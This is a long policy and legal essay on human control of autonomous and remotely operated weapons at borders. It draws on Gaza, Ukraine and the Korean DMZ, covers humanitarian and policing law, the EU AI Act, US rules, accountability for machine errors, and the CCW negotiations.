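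A gun that needs an operator's approval cannot fire when the operator is dead or the link is down. Requiring approval protects a farmer who strays near the fence, but on 7 October it also helped the attackers. The observers had lacked authority well before they lost their cameras. For months, some had reported unusual training on the Gaza side, and their superiors had dismissed the reports. In February 2025 the army released the main findings of its own inquiry, acknowledging that it had failed to protect civilians, kept too few soldiers on the boundary, and relied too heavily on the barrier and on advance warning.

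Allowing the guns to fire by themselves would have helped at some posts where only the link failed, but not where a drone had destroyed the gun or its cameras. It could also have done great harm, because within hours attackers, Israeli soldiers, fleeing civilians and hostages were all moving near the fence. A turret programmed to shoot anyone approaching the barrier could have killed hostages whom their captors were taking into Gaza.

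Backup links and soldiers close enough to respond would have been safer remedies. Israel has since kept more troops near the boundary, cleared a buffer zone inside Gaza, and sent remotely driven bulldozers into built-up areas there. The bulldozers protect soldiers from booby traps and ambushes but do not replace the guards who were missing in 2023.

### Ukraine's robots

Ukrainian soldiers use robots to help hold the front line against the Russian army because drones kill people who move in the open. Leicester describes the Lyut, a small robot with a 7.62 mm machine gun that serves as a mobile turret and draws fire so that Ukrainian troops can locate Russian positions. Its operator can control it from 700 metres away, which is much safer than sitting beside the gun but still well within range of mortars and drones.

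In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only aerial drones and ground robots. Ukrainian soldiers later said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, returning periodically for ammunition and maintenance. Units that publicise these feats also want recruits and donations, so their accounts are better evidence that such operations happen than of how often they succeed.

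A position "held by a robot" still needs several people to run it. Watching one robot's camera day and night in eight-hour shifts takes at least three operators, besides the people who repair and reload it. Attack drones that a pilot flies through a video headset usually have a crew of two or more for each aircraft in the air. Having several people for each machine is a large part of why these Ukrainian crews can judge what their weapons are doing, whereas border agencies hope that one person will supervise many machines.

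Jamming makes this close control hard to maintain. A drone that depends on a radio link may lose it near the target, where the enemy's jammers are strongest. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that steers the drone at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still clear, and the drone then follows the target without further commands.

The pilot chooses the target but cannot change that decision after the drone loses its link. If a hypothetical drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands in that time, nobody can accept his surrender and call off the attack. The software might also lose track of the man it was following and lock onto someone beside him.

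Both armies also use drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. The pilot keeps video and control until the end of the flight, as long as the fibre stays intact. A fixed border gun can use a buried cable, and the standard Super aEgis II already has a wired connection. Jamming is therefore a weaker reason for autonomy at a border post than on a drone. Attackers can still cut a cable or bomb the control room, so a post would need more than one link.

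| Condition | Korea | Gaza before and on 7 October | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good sensors, but forest hides people and a picture rarely shows what they intend | Close views until attackers hit the cameras | A narrow video picture that jamming can spoil |
| Time | Often hours with a lone walker, seconds in an assault | Very little once the attack began | Often seconds, and none after a drone loses its link |
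| Means to intervene | A remote trigger and loudspeaker, with fewer soldiers nearby in future | Lost where links or guns failed | Lost under jamming, unless a cable carries the commands |
| Authority to refuse | Reportedly an operator and a commander for each SGR-A1 | Operators could withhold fire, but superiors could ignore observers' warnings | A pilot can refuse a target until the software takes over |
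| Answerability | Fairly clear for a manual shot, less so for whoever changes the settings | The army accepted blame as an institution | Clear for the choice of target, less clear if the software switches to someone else |

### Checking that a person fires

Suppose an army invites inspectors to a border post and promises that a person fires every shot. The gun's settings screen accurately shows "human in the loop" during the visit, but an officer could change the setting that evening.

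Random visits could easily miss occasional use of automatic fire. If the army used it on 5 percent of days, chosen at random, a single surprise visit would have a 5 percent chance of discovering it. Inspectors would need 59 visits to have a 95 percent chance. In practice, an army would also be most likely to switch to automatic fire during a crisis, when it would be least willing to let inspectors in.

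The US Army deliberately left out any physical connection between the software and the trigger in ATLAS, a system that finds targets and aims a 50 mm cannon, Breaking Defense reported. Wiring is easier to inspect than software, and an engineer can confirm in an afternoon that a wire is missing. The army's acquisition chief said that it might later explore a less hands-on arrangement, but that would require rebuilding the weapon, which is harder to hide than changing a setting.

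An unstaffed post cannot copy this design exactly, because nobody is there to pull the trigger. If the remote operator's command travels to the gun as data on a shared network, a program could probably imitate it. A better design would run a separate line from the operator's switch to a relay inside the gun, with no connection to the targeting computer. Inspectors could disconnect the switch, put a dummy in front of the gun, order the software to fire and confirm that the gun doesn't. They could then seal the relay box and check the seal at each visit.

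This would prove that someone must press the switch to fire, but not that they think before pressing it. TechSpot describes a gun called the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps has selected for defence against drones and which appears able to target people too. It detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then prompts an operator for approval. With a weapon like this, nearly all the judgement can come from the software even when a human gives the final command.

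A tamper-proof recorder could show some of what happened before an operator approved a shot. It would store the picture on the operator's screen, the software's label, and the times of the alert, the approval and the shot. If an operator had approved fifty proposals, each within half a second, an investigator could reasonably conclude that he had not examined them. An army will not want to give these recordings to a rival, since they show where its cameras cannot see. It could give them to a court or parliamentary committee in its own country, or deposit a digital fingerprint of each file with an outside body, which could later detect any alteration without having seen the pictures.

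Without records, outsiders have to guess from the damage who or what chose a target. Bode and Huelss mention a 2016 attack in Nagorno-Karabakh in which Azerbaijan reportedly used an Israeli Harop drone to hit a bus, killing seven people, allegedly Armenian military volunteers. The Harop can seek out radars by itself, but a bus doesn't normally emit radar signals, so a person probably guided the drone to it. The Harop's known autonomous capability is therefore little evidence of who or what chose that target.

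### The case for letting the gun fire

Velez-Green makes the best military argument for a sentry gun with a person only on the loop. Human guards get tired, bored and frightened. South Korea has to defend a long border only 35 miles from Seoul, and North Korea could attack in several places at once. An operator who must approve each shot could fall behind in a mass assault, and even a short delay could let a sniper escape and shoot again. Guns that fire without waiting for approval would make an attack more likely to fail, and North Korea less likely to try one. Velez-Green thinks this could prevent a war, whereas campaigners fear that armed robots would make wars easier to start.

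The argument combines benefits that require different amounts of autonomy. A remotely operated gun already keeps soldiers out of range, and good detection software monitors reliably all night. Neither requires the gun to fire without human approval. Automatic fire mainly adds speed, which matters against a sniper or a mass assault but hardly matters against one person slowly crossing a minefield.

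Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the danger. Velez-Green argues that South Korea could not admit to having autonomous guns, and Samsung publicly denied it. North Korean generals might still worry about a capability that South Korea denies, but less than about one it had demonstrated. Advertising automatic fire, however, would tell soldiers who might want to defect that the border guns will shoot them.

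Some ethicists object to removing all risk from one side of a conflict. Bode and Huelss cite the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argues that soldiers may kill each other only because each threatens the other. His argument seems too strong as a general rule, since armies have always tried to fight from safety and have a duty to protect their own troops. It is stronger at an unstaffed guard post, where an intruder may threaten only the equipment, although an armed group that gets past the post could threaten many people behind it.

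### Who enters a cleared zone

Automatic fire also requires assuming that anyone in front of the gun is a lawful target. Velez-Green says that the DMZ has no civilians and that most refugees leave North Korea through China, so defenders can reasonably presume that anyone who gets within range is a combatant. He reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat every person in the DMZ as an enemy. He would not use such a gun on the US–Mexico border, where few people crossing are a military threat.

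SIPRI notes that some lawyers accept a version of this argument where civilians are unlikely to be present and force would be proportionate. Others think the guns' inability to distinguish civilians from soldiers rules out full autonomy anywhere. The argument also depends on a factual claim about who walks into the zone, which recent crossings can test.

**People who defect** are the clearest counterexample. A North Korean soldier crossed in June 2026 and said he wanted to defect. He was the fourth North Korean to cross since June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026). The others were a staff sergeant seeking to defect and two civilians, one of whom South Koreans rescued in a river estuary. None of the four had come to attack. Four cases are few, and the count would miss any uncaught spy, but they show that the presumption can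 be badly wrong in a quiet year.

One of the civilians crossed on foot in July 2025. *North Korean man makes rare direct land crossing to South* (Oelofse and Connor, 2025) reports that South Korean surveillance equipment detected him before dawn near a stream inside the DMZ. He stayed mostly still in daylight to avoid capture, and the forest made him hard to track. When soldiers approached him that night, he asked who they were, and they said they were from the South Korean military and would guide him to safety. The operation took about 20 hours and involved a significant number of troops.

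Until the soldiers spoke to him, he had behaved much as an infiltrator would, moving in the dark and hiding by day. Software that looks for raised hands would not have recognised a surrender, because he had no reason to raise his hands when he didn't know anyone was watching. DODAAM was reportedly working on software that would judge friend or foe by uniform, which would classify a defecting soldier as a foe. In this case the cameras detected him, and people then spent most of a day finding out what he wanted. With 6,000 guards instead of 22,000, the army will need to keep enough of them free for this work.

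People who flee can look even more dangerous. In November 2017 the North Korean soldier Oh Chong-song ran south across the line at Panmunjom, the truce village inside the DMZ, while his comrades shot at him. South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety. A motion sensor would have registered a man in enemy uniform running towards the South, with gunfire behind him. A person could work out that the North Koreans were shooting at him, but a gun set to fire at intruders might have killed him.

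Armed soldiers may cross a border by mistake, with no intention of attacking. In June 2024, 20 to 30 North Korean soldiers doing construction work crossed the line, the second such incident that month, according to ABC News' *South Korean soldiers fire warning shots after North Korean troops cross border*. The South's military believed that both crossings were unintentional. Its troops fired warning shots, and the North Koreans went back. An automatic gun set to fire on anyone who crossed could have killed the whole work party and given North Korea a reason to retaliate, which weakens the claim that automatic fire keeps the peace.

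**People who surrender** need someone to accept their surrender. According to the Ukrainian brigade that captured them in July 2025, the Russian soldiers held up a written sign and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines. The capture worked because people were watching the video and could hold their fire. Human control does not guarantee such restraint, though. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza shot dead three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors and were carrying a white cloth. The army later said this had violated its rules of engagement. A machine that reliably recognised white flags might have done better than those soldiers, so such software would be valuable for preventing a gun from firing. Treating the absence of a white flag as a reason to shoot is much riskier.

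A zone can also stop being empty. DW reported that South Korea plans to narrow the restricted civilian zone south of the border from 10 km to an average of 6 km, starting in 2027. Farmers had long complained about the restrictions. The change would not let them into the DMZ, but it would bring more people closer to it, where some may get lost. In Gaza, after the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces held the land behind a "yellow line" and shot people who crossed it, some of them before the army had finished marking it. Whoever declares a zone closed has to be sure that people know where it begins and are able to stay out.

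The assumption that anyone crossing the line is an attacker is most plausible during an invasion, when hundreds of armed people cross together and almost nobody is there by mistake. An army could require human approval before its guns fire in ordinary times, and let a senior commander switch a particular stretch to automatic fire once an invasion began. The commander would need to know exactly what the switch did, unlike the officer in 2003 who made Patriot launchers ready without realising that they would fire. The permission should also expire after an hour or so unless the commander renews it, because the first people to walk towards the guns after an assault may be wounded or surrendering.

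## Which law applies at a border, and who answers for mistakes

Different law governs the use of force at a border during an invasion than at ordinary times. An officer who switches a border gun to automatic fire during an invasion may be acting lawfully. If the officer leaves that setting on for an ordinary night, when the people crossing are smugglers and refugees, the first death will probably be an unlawful killing, even if the gun works exactly as it did during the invasion.

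### Two sets of rules for force

In an armed conflict, the main rules come from international humanitarian law. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters and other military targets without waiting for them to threaten anyone. The rule of *distinction* forbids attacking civilians directly. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Soldiers must also take *precautions* by doing whatever is feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

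In peacetime, human rights law governs the use of force by border guards, police and soldiers doing police work. They may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort, to protect someone from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, though lawyers dispute the exact threshold, as the legal researcher Maya Brehm notes in *Defending the Boundary* (2017). The state also has duties before and after any shooting. It must plan operations so that guards seldom need to shoot, and equip them with less-lethal weapons. Its rules must require a "careful assessment of the surrounding circumstances" before anyone shoots, and it must investigate deaths. A state can breach these duties even if the guard who fired did nothing wrong.

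Smuggling and unauthorised crossings do not amount to an armed conflict. Most legal scholars hold that almost any use of armed force by one state against another is an armed conflict, but fighting with an armed group counts only if the group is organised and the violence reaches a certain intensity. Even during an armed conflict, policing rules govern whatever is not part of the fighting. When Palestinians protested along the Gaza fence in 2018, Israel's government told its Supreme Court that it applied law-enforcement rules to live fire against rioters, although it was in an armed conflict with Hamas.

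Brehm also considers a sentry robot that guards a border in peacetime and mistakenly fires on the neighbouring state's border guards. She concludes that this would not start an armed conflict, because nobody intended to wage war, so policing rules would still apply to the shots. But the neighbour could reasonably assume the attack was deliberate and shoot back.

The law that governs a border gun can therefore change overnight, even if the gun does not move. According to Brehm, a human must have enough control to determine in good time which rules apply and to adapt the operation to them.

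### Three people and a long object

Suppose an armed patrol robot detects three people walking towards a border at two in the morning. Its thermal camera shows one of them carrying something long and thin, which could be a rifle, a walking stick or a tripod.

| What is really there | In the fighting of an armed conflict | In policing |
|---|---|---|
| Three civilians, one with a stick | No attack | Guards may stop and question them |
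| An enemy soldier with a rifle, and two civilians | Lawful to attack the soldier, if the expected harm to the civilians is not excessive | Lethal force only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and nothing less will stop him |
| A smuggler with a rifle on his shoulder | No attack, unless he takes part in the fighting | Guards may try to arrest him |
| A smuggler aiming a rifle at a guard | Policing rules would normally apply, even during a war | Lethal force if nothing less will protect the guard |
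| Someone aiming a rifle at the robot, with nobody nearby | Lawful to attack an enemy soldier | No lethal force merely to save the robot |

In war, the attacker first has to establish who the three people are. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even while walking away, unless he is wounded or surrendering, but an armed person may be a farmer. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker has to treat them as one. An army that sends a robot will find it hard to argue that it had no time to check, because a closer look puts only the robot at risk.

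In policing, the case for shooting depends much less on who the man with the long object is than on what he is about to do and how else someone could stop him. Shooting him is therefore harder to justify legally at an unstaffed post than at a staffed one, because there may be no life there to protect.

The law of war is sometimes stricter than human rights law. It forbids, without exception, direct attacks on civilians who are not taking part in the fighting, whereas human rights law allows lethal force against anyone if it is absolutely necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. A robot that fires tear gas could therefore be lawful in ordinary policing but unlawful in battle.

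### The case against a weapon that fires at whoever appears

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that such weapons, once developed for war, could spread to policing, where their use would probably violate human rights law. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 article on domestic law enforcement, arguing that decisions about force require more personal involvement in policing than in war.

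Their case can be set out in steps:

1. On a peacetime border, policing rules govern the use of force.
2. Those rules allow a potentially lethal shot only if this particular person poses a grave threat at that moment and nothing less would stop it.
3. A weapon triggered by a person's presence fires because someone has come within range or fits a general description. It does not check for a threat or for alternatives.
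4. Nobody else makes those checks in time, because whoever switched the weapon on did not know who would come.
5. The weapon therefore fires without the assessment that could make the shot lawful.

The European Court of Human Rights has come close to ruling on an autonomous border weapon. East Germany lined part of its border with mines and with devices on the fence that fired when someone disturbed a wire. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court found that Germany was entitled to convict three senior East German officials over the deaths of people trying to flee. It condemned the mines and firing devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect.

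A modern gun might fire only when its software detects someone aiming a rifle at a guard, which AI could quite plausibly recognise. The ICRC's proposed ban would still cover that gun, because it extends to any target profile that represents a person. It is less clear whether the gun would violate policing law. It checks for a threat but not for alternatives, such as whether the guard could take cover or whether a shout would make the person lower the rifle.

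If software learned to weigh those alternatives as well, critics could object only that a human must do the weighing. Brehm takes this view, arguing that people must be "continuously and actively" engaged in every use of force outside wartime fighting. Heyns thought that a machine's decision to kill also violates the victim's dignity. Courts developed the existing rules with human officers in mind, and Brehm found few cases on automated killing. The argument is therefore very strong against a gun that fires at anyone who appears, but more open to dispute against one that could judge threats.

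Any force by police has to be necessary and proportionate, even if a robot fires only tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets, though the rule that force must be a last resort to protect life is then less relevant. A robot that gassed everyone who came near would also gas someone who was standing still with raised hands or who wanted to ask for asylum. "Non-lethal" weapons can also kill, for instance if a projectile hits someone's head or gas drives a person into a river. These rules don't apply to a robot that only switches on a light or plays a recorded warning, since neither is a use of force in the ordinary sense.

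Another reply is that a human authorised the shot, like the commander in the earlier example who fenced off an area and put up signs before activating a robot there. But she knew nothing about the people she was authorising force against, and trespassing in a fenced area with signs does not make someone a threat to anyone's life.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa considered a simpler version of this arrangement. A couple had rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire at whoever opened a bedroom door. It hit a thief in the leg, and the court made the couple pay him damages because owners may not use a device to inflict force that they could not lawfully use in person. The ruling concerned private property in one state, but its reasoning suits an unstaffed border post well. Prior authorisation could at best excuse a shot if the person who turned up happened to be a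 deadly threat, and the commander would be risking other people's lives on that assumption.

### What the war treaty and the EU's AI Act leave out

The CCW develops the law of armed conflict, so a new agreement under it could leave border police free to use a gun that the same country's army had given up. The ICRC's wording would narrow this gap in practice. It would ban developing such weapons as well as using them, so manufacturers would have none to sell to the police.

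The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if border authorities use it to detect, recognise or identify people, according to the current text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of towers and unmanned platforms whose alerts trigger a patrol.

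Putting a person in the loop does not exempt a system from this classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Using a tower for rescues as well does not exempt it either, because mixed use counts as border control. A system that only supports search and rescue is outside the border category, but it might still be high-risk if it decides whom emergency services should reach first, since the Act lists such systems separately.

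The Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". These duties cover much of what meaningful human control requires, including the authority to refuse.

The Act's article on human oversight sets no limit on how many towers one person may supervise or how long an alert may wait. A court could still decide that a supervisor who could not keep up with her alerts was not overseeing the system "effectively", or that she lacked the "necessary support" the Act also requires. An agency would be unwise to rely on the absence of explicit limits, but it is not yet certain how judges will interpret the article.

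The Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a live camera. Border authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this check disproportionate. The exemption doesn't affect towers that detect people without trying to identify them, because the check never applied to those towers.

A larger gap is that the Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. An army tower that watches only for an invasion is exempt, but if it also alerts border guards to migrants, its purpose is no longer exclusively military. Governments that describe migration itself as a threat to national security might try to exempt their whole border network, but the word "exclusively" would make this difficult for a system that mostly leads to ordinary arrests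 and asylum claims.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless a significant design change makes the rules apply sooner. A border force that installs a tower in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply.

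### Is there really no American rule?

Some federal rules already apply to how CBP uses uncrewed vehicles, whether autonomous or remotely controlled. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in its proposal on mobile sentry devices that no federal regulation governs such use, which is too broad if read literally. Federal aviation rules govern drone flights. An immigration enforcement regulation, 8 CFR 287.8, allows officers to use deadly force only if they have reasonable grounds to believe it necessary to protect someone from imminent danger of death or serious injury. That regulation would surely bind an agent who fired a remotely operated gun as much as one who fired a pistol. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures, also limits shootings by police.

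In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep it under human oversight. But this was a memorandum on how agencies should manage AI, so someone injured by a robot could hardly use it as the basis for a lawsuit.

The claim is much stronger if it means that these rules were not written with patrol robots in mind. The test in the immigration regulation is what an officer reasonably believed, but if a robot acts by itself, there may be no officer whose belief can be assessed. The regulation also does not specify how close a robot may come to a person, how long it may follow them or who has to be watching. Congress, meanwhile, has made funding for new towers conditional on their ability to work without continuous human command.

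Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, binds only the Department of Defense and is based on the assumption that robots will meet enemy combatants, so CBP could not adopt it unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists warns that under such a policy, a robot on a routine patrol could kill someone without breaking the rules, as long as a human was in control.

Its own proposal treats everyone a robot meets as a non-combatant. It would forbid all force, keep robots at least two feet away from people, and ban using them to threaten anyone with arrest. A robot could bring water or open a video link to an agent, but it would have to put the water down and let the person come to get it.

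In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. The proposed total ban on force would prevent CBP from doing the same, even if agents had no other way to stop someone who was shooting at them. The ban still seems sensible for routine work, because such cases are rare on a patrol and an agency that keeps armed robots for them may be tempted to use the robots more widely. An exception for a shooting in progress would be reasonable if a named officer had to operate the robot throughout.

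### Whom to blame when the machine chose

Rules are of limited use if nobody answers for breaking them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible when a truly autonomous weapon breaks the rules. His example was an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered.

The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned the army that it could make mistakes, and they could not predict every choice it would make. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame her for its decisions. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

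His argument depends on nobody being able to foresee or control what the weapon does, but people can often foresee roughly how many mistakes a machine will make. Suppose tests show that a border gun mistakes one walking stick in 100 for a rifle, and 1,000 people with sticks pass it in a year. The commander can expect about ten such mistakes, even though she cannot know whom it will shoot. If she lets it fire without human approval, she is responsible for those deaths in much the same way as someone who shoots into a dark street.

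Sparrow's problem remains when a weapon passes every reasonable test and then does something the tests gave no sign of. The commander would then be to blame only if she should have known that the tests were too narrow. Tracing requires that someone both understands the system and accepts that they must answer for it, which is a way to settle who is responsible before anyone is hurt.

Lawyers often reply to Sparrow with the doctrine of *command responsibility*, under which commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is a poor fit for robots because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. A prosecutor would instead have to charge the commander over her own decision to deploy the weapon. The East German convictions show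 that courts can punish senior people for deaths at a border where they were not present. But those border defences worked as intended, and it is much harder to prove a crime when a weapon does something unintended.

*State responsibility* does not require a guilty individual. A state is responsible for what its army and border guards do and owes reparation for unlawful harm, whether a soldier or a program chose the target. This is a good answer to who should pay, but a less satisfying one to Sparrow, who wanted a person who could justly be blamed. Taxpayers may also bear the cost while the people who approved the weapon keep their jobs.

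Victims may also struggle to bring a claim, especially if the bullet crosses the border. In 2010 a US Border Patrol agent standing in Texas shot dead Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old on the Mexican side. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that his parents could not sue the agent for damages under the Constitution. European judges have sometimes been more open to such claims. Brehm cites a case in which they treated Turkey as answerable for deaths from its helicopter fire near the Iranian border, whichever side the victims had been on. But they had earlier rejected a claim over NATO bombing abroad, so the law is unsettled even in Europe.

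### One missed alert

In practice, an agency that wants someone to blame can usually blame whoever was at the console. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

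One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, when it was stuck open. The panel's designers had made this mistake easy to make.

Operators can share the blame, however. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the driver's inattention, Uber's weak safety procedures and the company's failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. The driver and the company each remain responsible for their part in the accident.

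An invented case shows how to divide the blame. A tower detects a man lying still in the desert and raises an alert at 02:14. The supervisor covers 23 towers, as in the earlier queue example, so she takes 19 minutes to reach the alert. She looks at the image for four seconds, mistakes the man for a cow and dismisses the alert. Hikers find his body a week later.

The software was right and a human made the error, so this is not Sparrow's problem. Whoever at the agency assigned 23 towers to one person could have predicted that such errors would happen, though not that this man would be affected. If the towers send 20 real alerts a day and supervisors wrongly dismiss one in 50, about 12 such mistakes will happen every month.

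A fair inquiry would ask whether a competent colleague doing the same job, after as many hours on shift, would probably have done what the operator did. If so, the main responsibility lies with the managers who set the workload, even more so if she had complained about it. If she had dismissed 40 alerts in a minute to clear her screen before a break, she would deserve a good part of the blame, along with any manager who had noticed the habit and praised her speed.

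An inquiry needs more than console logs to answer this. The logs would record her four-second glance, but not the meeting where someone decided to give her 23 towers. Investigators who had only the logs would find her mistake but miss most of its causes.

| What to keep | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Times of the detection, the alert's arrival, her first look and her decision | Whether the delay arose in the software, the radio link, the queue or at her desk |
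| The picture as it appeared on her screen | Whether she could have recognised a person |
| All other alerts open or waiting at that moment | What she would have had to neglect to look for longer |
| Software version, alert threshold, and who last changed them | Whether a recent change had flooded her with false alarms |
| Her hours, breaks and training | Whether she was fit for the task and knew how the software fails |
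| Staffing orders, test results and complaints about workload | Who knew about the danger and could have reduced it |

The EU's AI Act will require makers and agencies to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This is much better than the 30 days CBP typically keeps footage, but it would not help if someone found the body after seven months. The requirement also covers only what the system records automatically, so the staffing orders and complaints need a separate rule.

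It is also unclear who would have to open an inquiry. Human rights law requires an effective investigation when a state's use of force kills someone, but nobody used force against the man in the desert. The AI Act will require agencies to report a "serious incident", which it defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or certain other harms. An agency could argue that its system worked perfectly and only the supervisor failed.

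A border agency should therefore have to preserve all these records whenever someone dies or is seriously injured within range of its machines, before anyone has decided who was at fault. An outside investigator should hold a copy, because otherwise the managers who set the workload would control the evidence about it.

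## What states accept, and where they disagree

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that describes such weapons and the human control they need. In November the same countries could not agree to turn it into binding law. Even a binding version would cover a border gun only during armed conflict, not in ordinary policing.

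### One objection is enough

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if nobody formally objects. Any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A government that dislikes a text can also let it pass and put its own interpretation on record. This helps diplomats reach an agreement, but two states may accept the same sentence and mean different things by it.

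SIPRI notes that critics often complain that the CCW's consensus rule has let a few participants block progress. In its defence, the rule keeps the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons in the negotiations. States agreed to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and both Koreas have joined neither treaty. Several of those countries have heavily armed borders.

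In 2023 the parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025, June 2026, 7 July and 3 September before the final report. On 4 September, the last day, in den Bosch "stopped the clock", which lets a conference run past its deadline, and called the delegates back for 7:30 that evening, according to a United Nations transcript. They then adopted the report.

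### A definition based on capability

Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system must combine at least one weapon with other technology "operating together", and must be able to find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the paragraph and compares it with earlier drafts.

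Before the group adopted the wording, in den Bosch read out his understanding of it, which was that a system's capabilities matter and its intended purpose and main function do not. The group had considered proposals based on intended purpose and main function but had not adopted them.

South Korea's Super aEgis II turret counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 because it can fire on its own, even though its seller has said that every customer keeps it in manual mode. The older SGR-A1 counts only if it has the autonomous mode that Samsung denied. A gun whose targeting software is not connected to its trigger would not count.

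A definition based on capability is easier to check than one based on settings, which an officer can change between inspections. But it is unclear how much modification a gun may need before it stops being "capable". The maker of the REX MKII patrol robot said it could make the weapon autonomous if a user wanted. If that takes only a ten-minute software update, it would be odd to say the robot isn't capable of autonomy. But if the definition also includes guns that need new hardware, it could cover almost any remote-controlled gun.

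In den Bosch also explained an exception for attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone that loses its radio link after its pilot has marked a vehicle probably falls under that exception. A sentry gun set to attack "armed people in this zone" does not, because its operators choose only a category and its software determines who fits that category.

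A weapon that cannot fire until a person approves the shot falls outside the definition, even if the person knows almost nothing about the target. The new text would therefore help neither the guard in an earlier example, who has to approve shots at a blurred figure, nor the person being targeted. SIPRI makes a related point about the group's earlier draft, which did not cover AI that only advises soldiers on whom to attack.

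Sari raises a separate concern about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that the new phrase means the same thing and only avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, because sensors and weapons in a modern network can combine in ways that nobody fixed in advance.

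On Sari's reading, an unarmed surveillance tower could become part of an autonomous weapon if it can pass targets to an armed robot nearby. The tower might then need the legal review that many states must carry out for new weapons. This seems useful, since an error in the tower's output may get someone killed, but this reading could also cover equipment that hardly matters.

### Where the word "human" went

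The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the time the group finished, the phrase was "control and human judgement", so "human" applied only to "judgement". Delegates spent much of the final week on this change of order.

Israel welcomed the change. According to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argued that the old phrase was easily read as a demand for continuous human supervision. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, planning the mission and deciding when to switch it on. The United Kingdom agreed with the new order for another reason. It thinks that armies need many kinds of control, some technical, and that the essential thing is for humans to make the judgements the law requires.

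Pakistan saw a danger in the same words, because if a text mentions "human judgement" but only "control", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. People set the area, the time limit and the type of target, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Norway called the reversal a major concession and would consider it only if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control.

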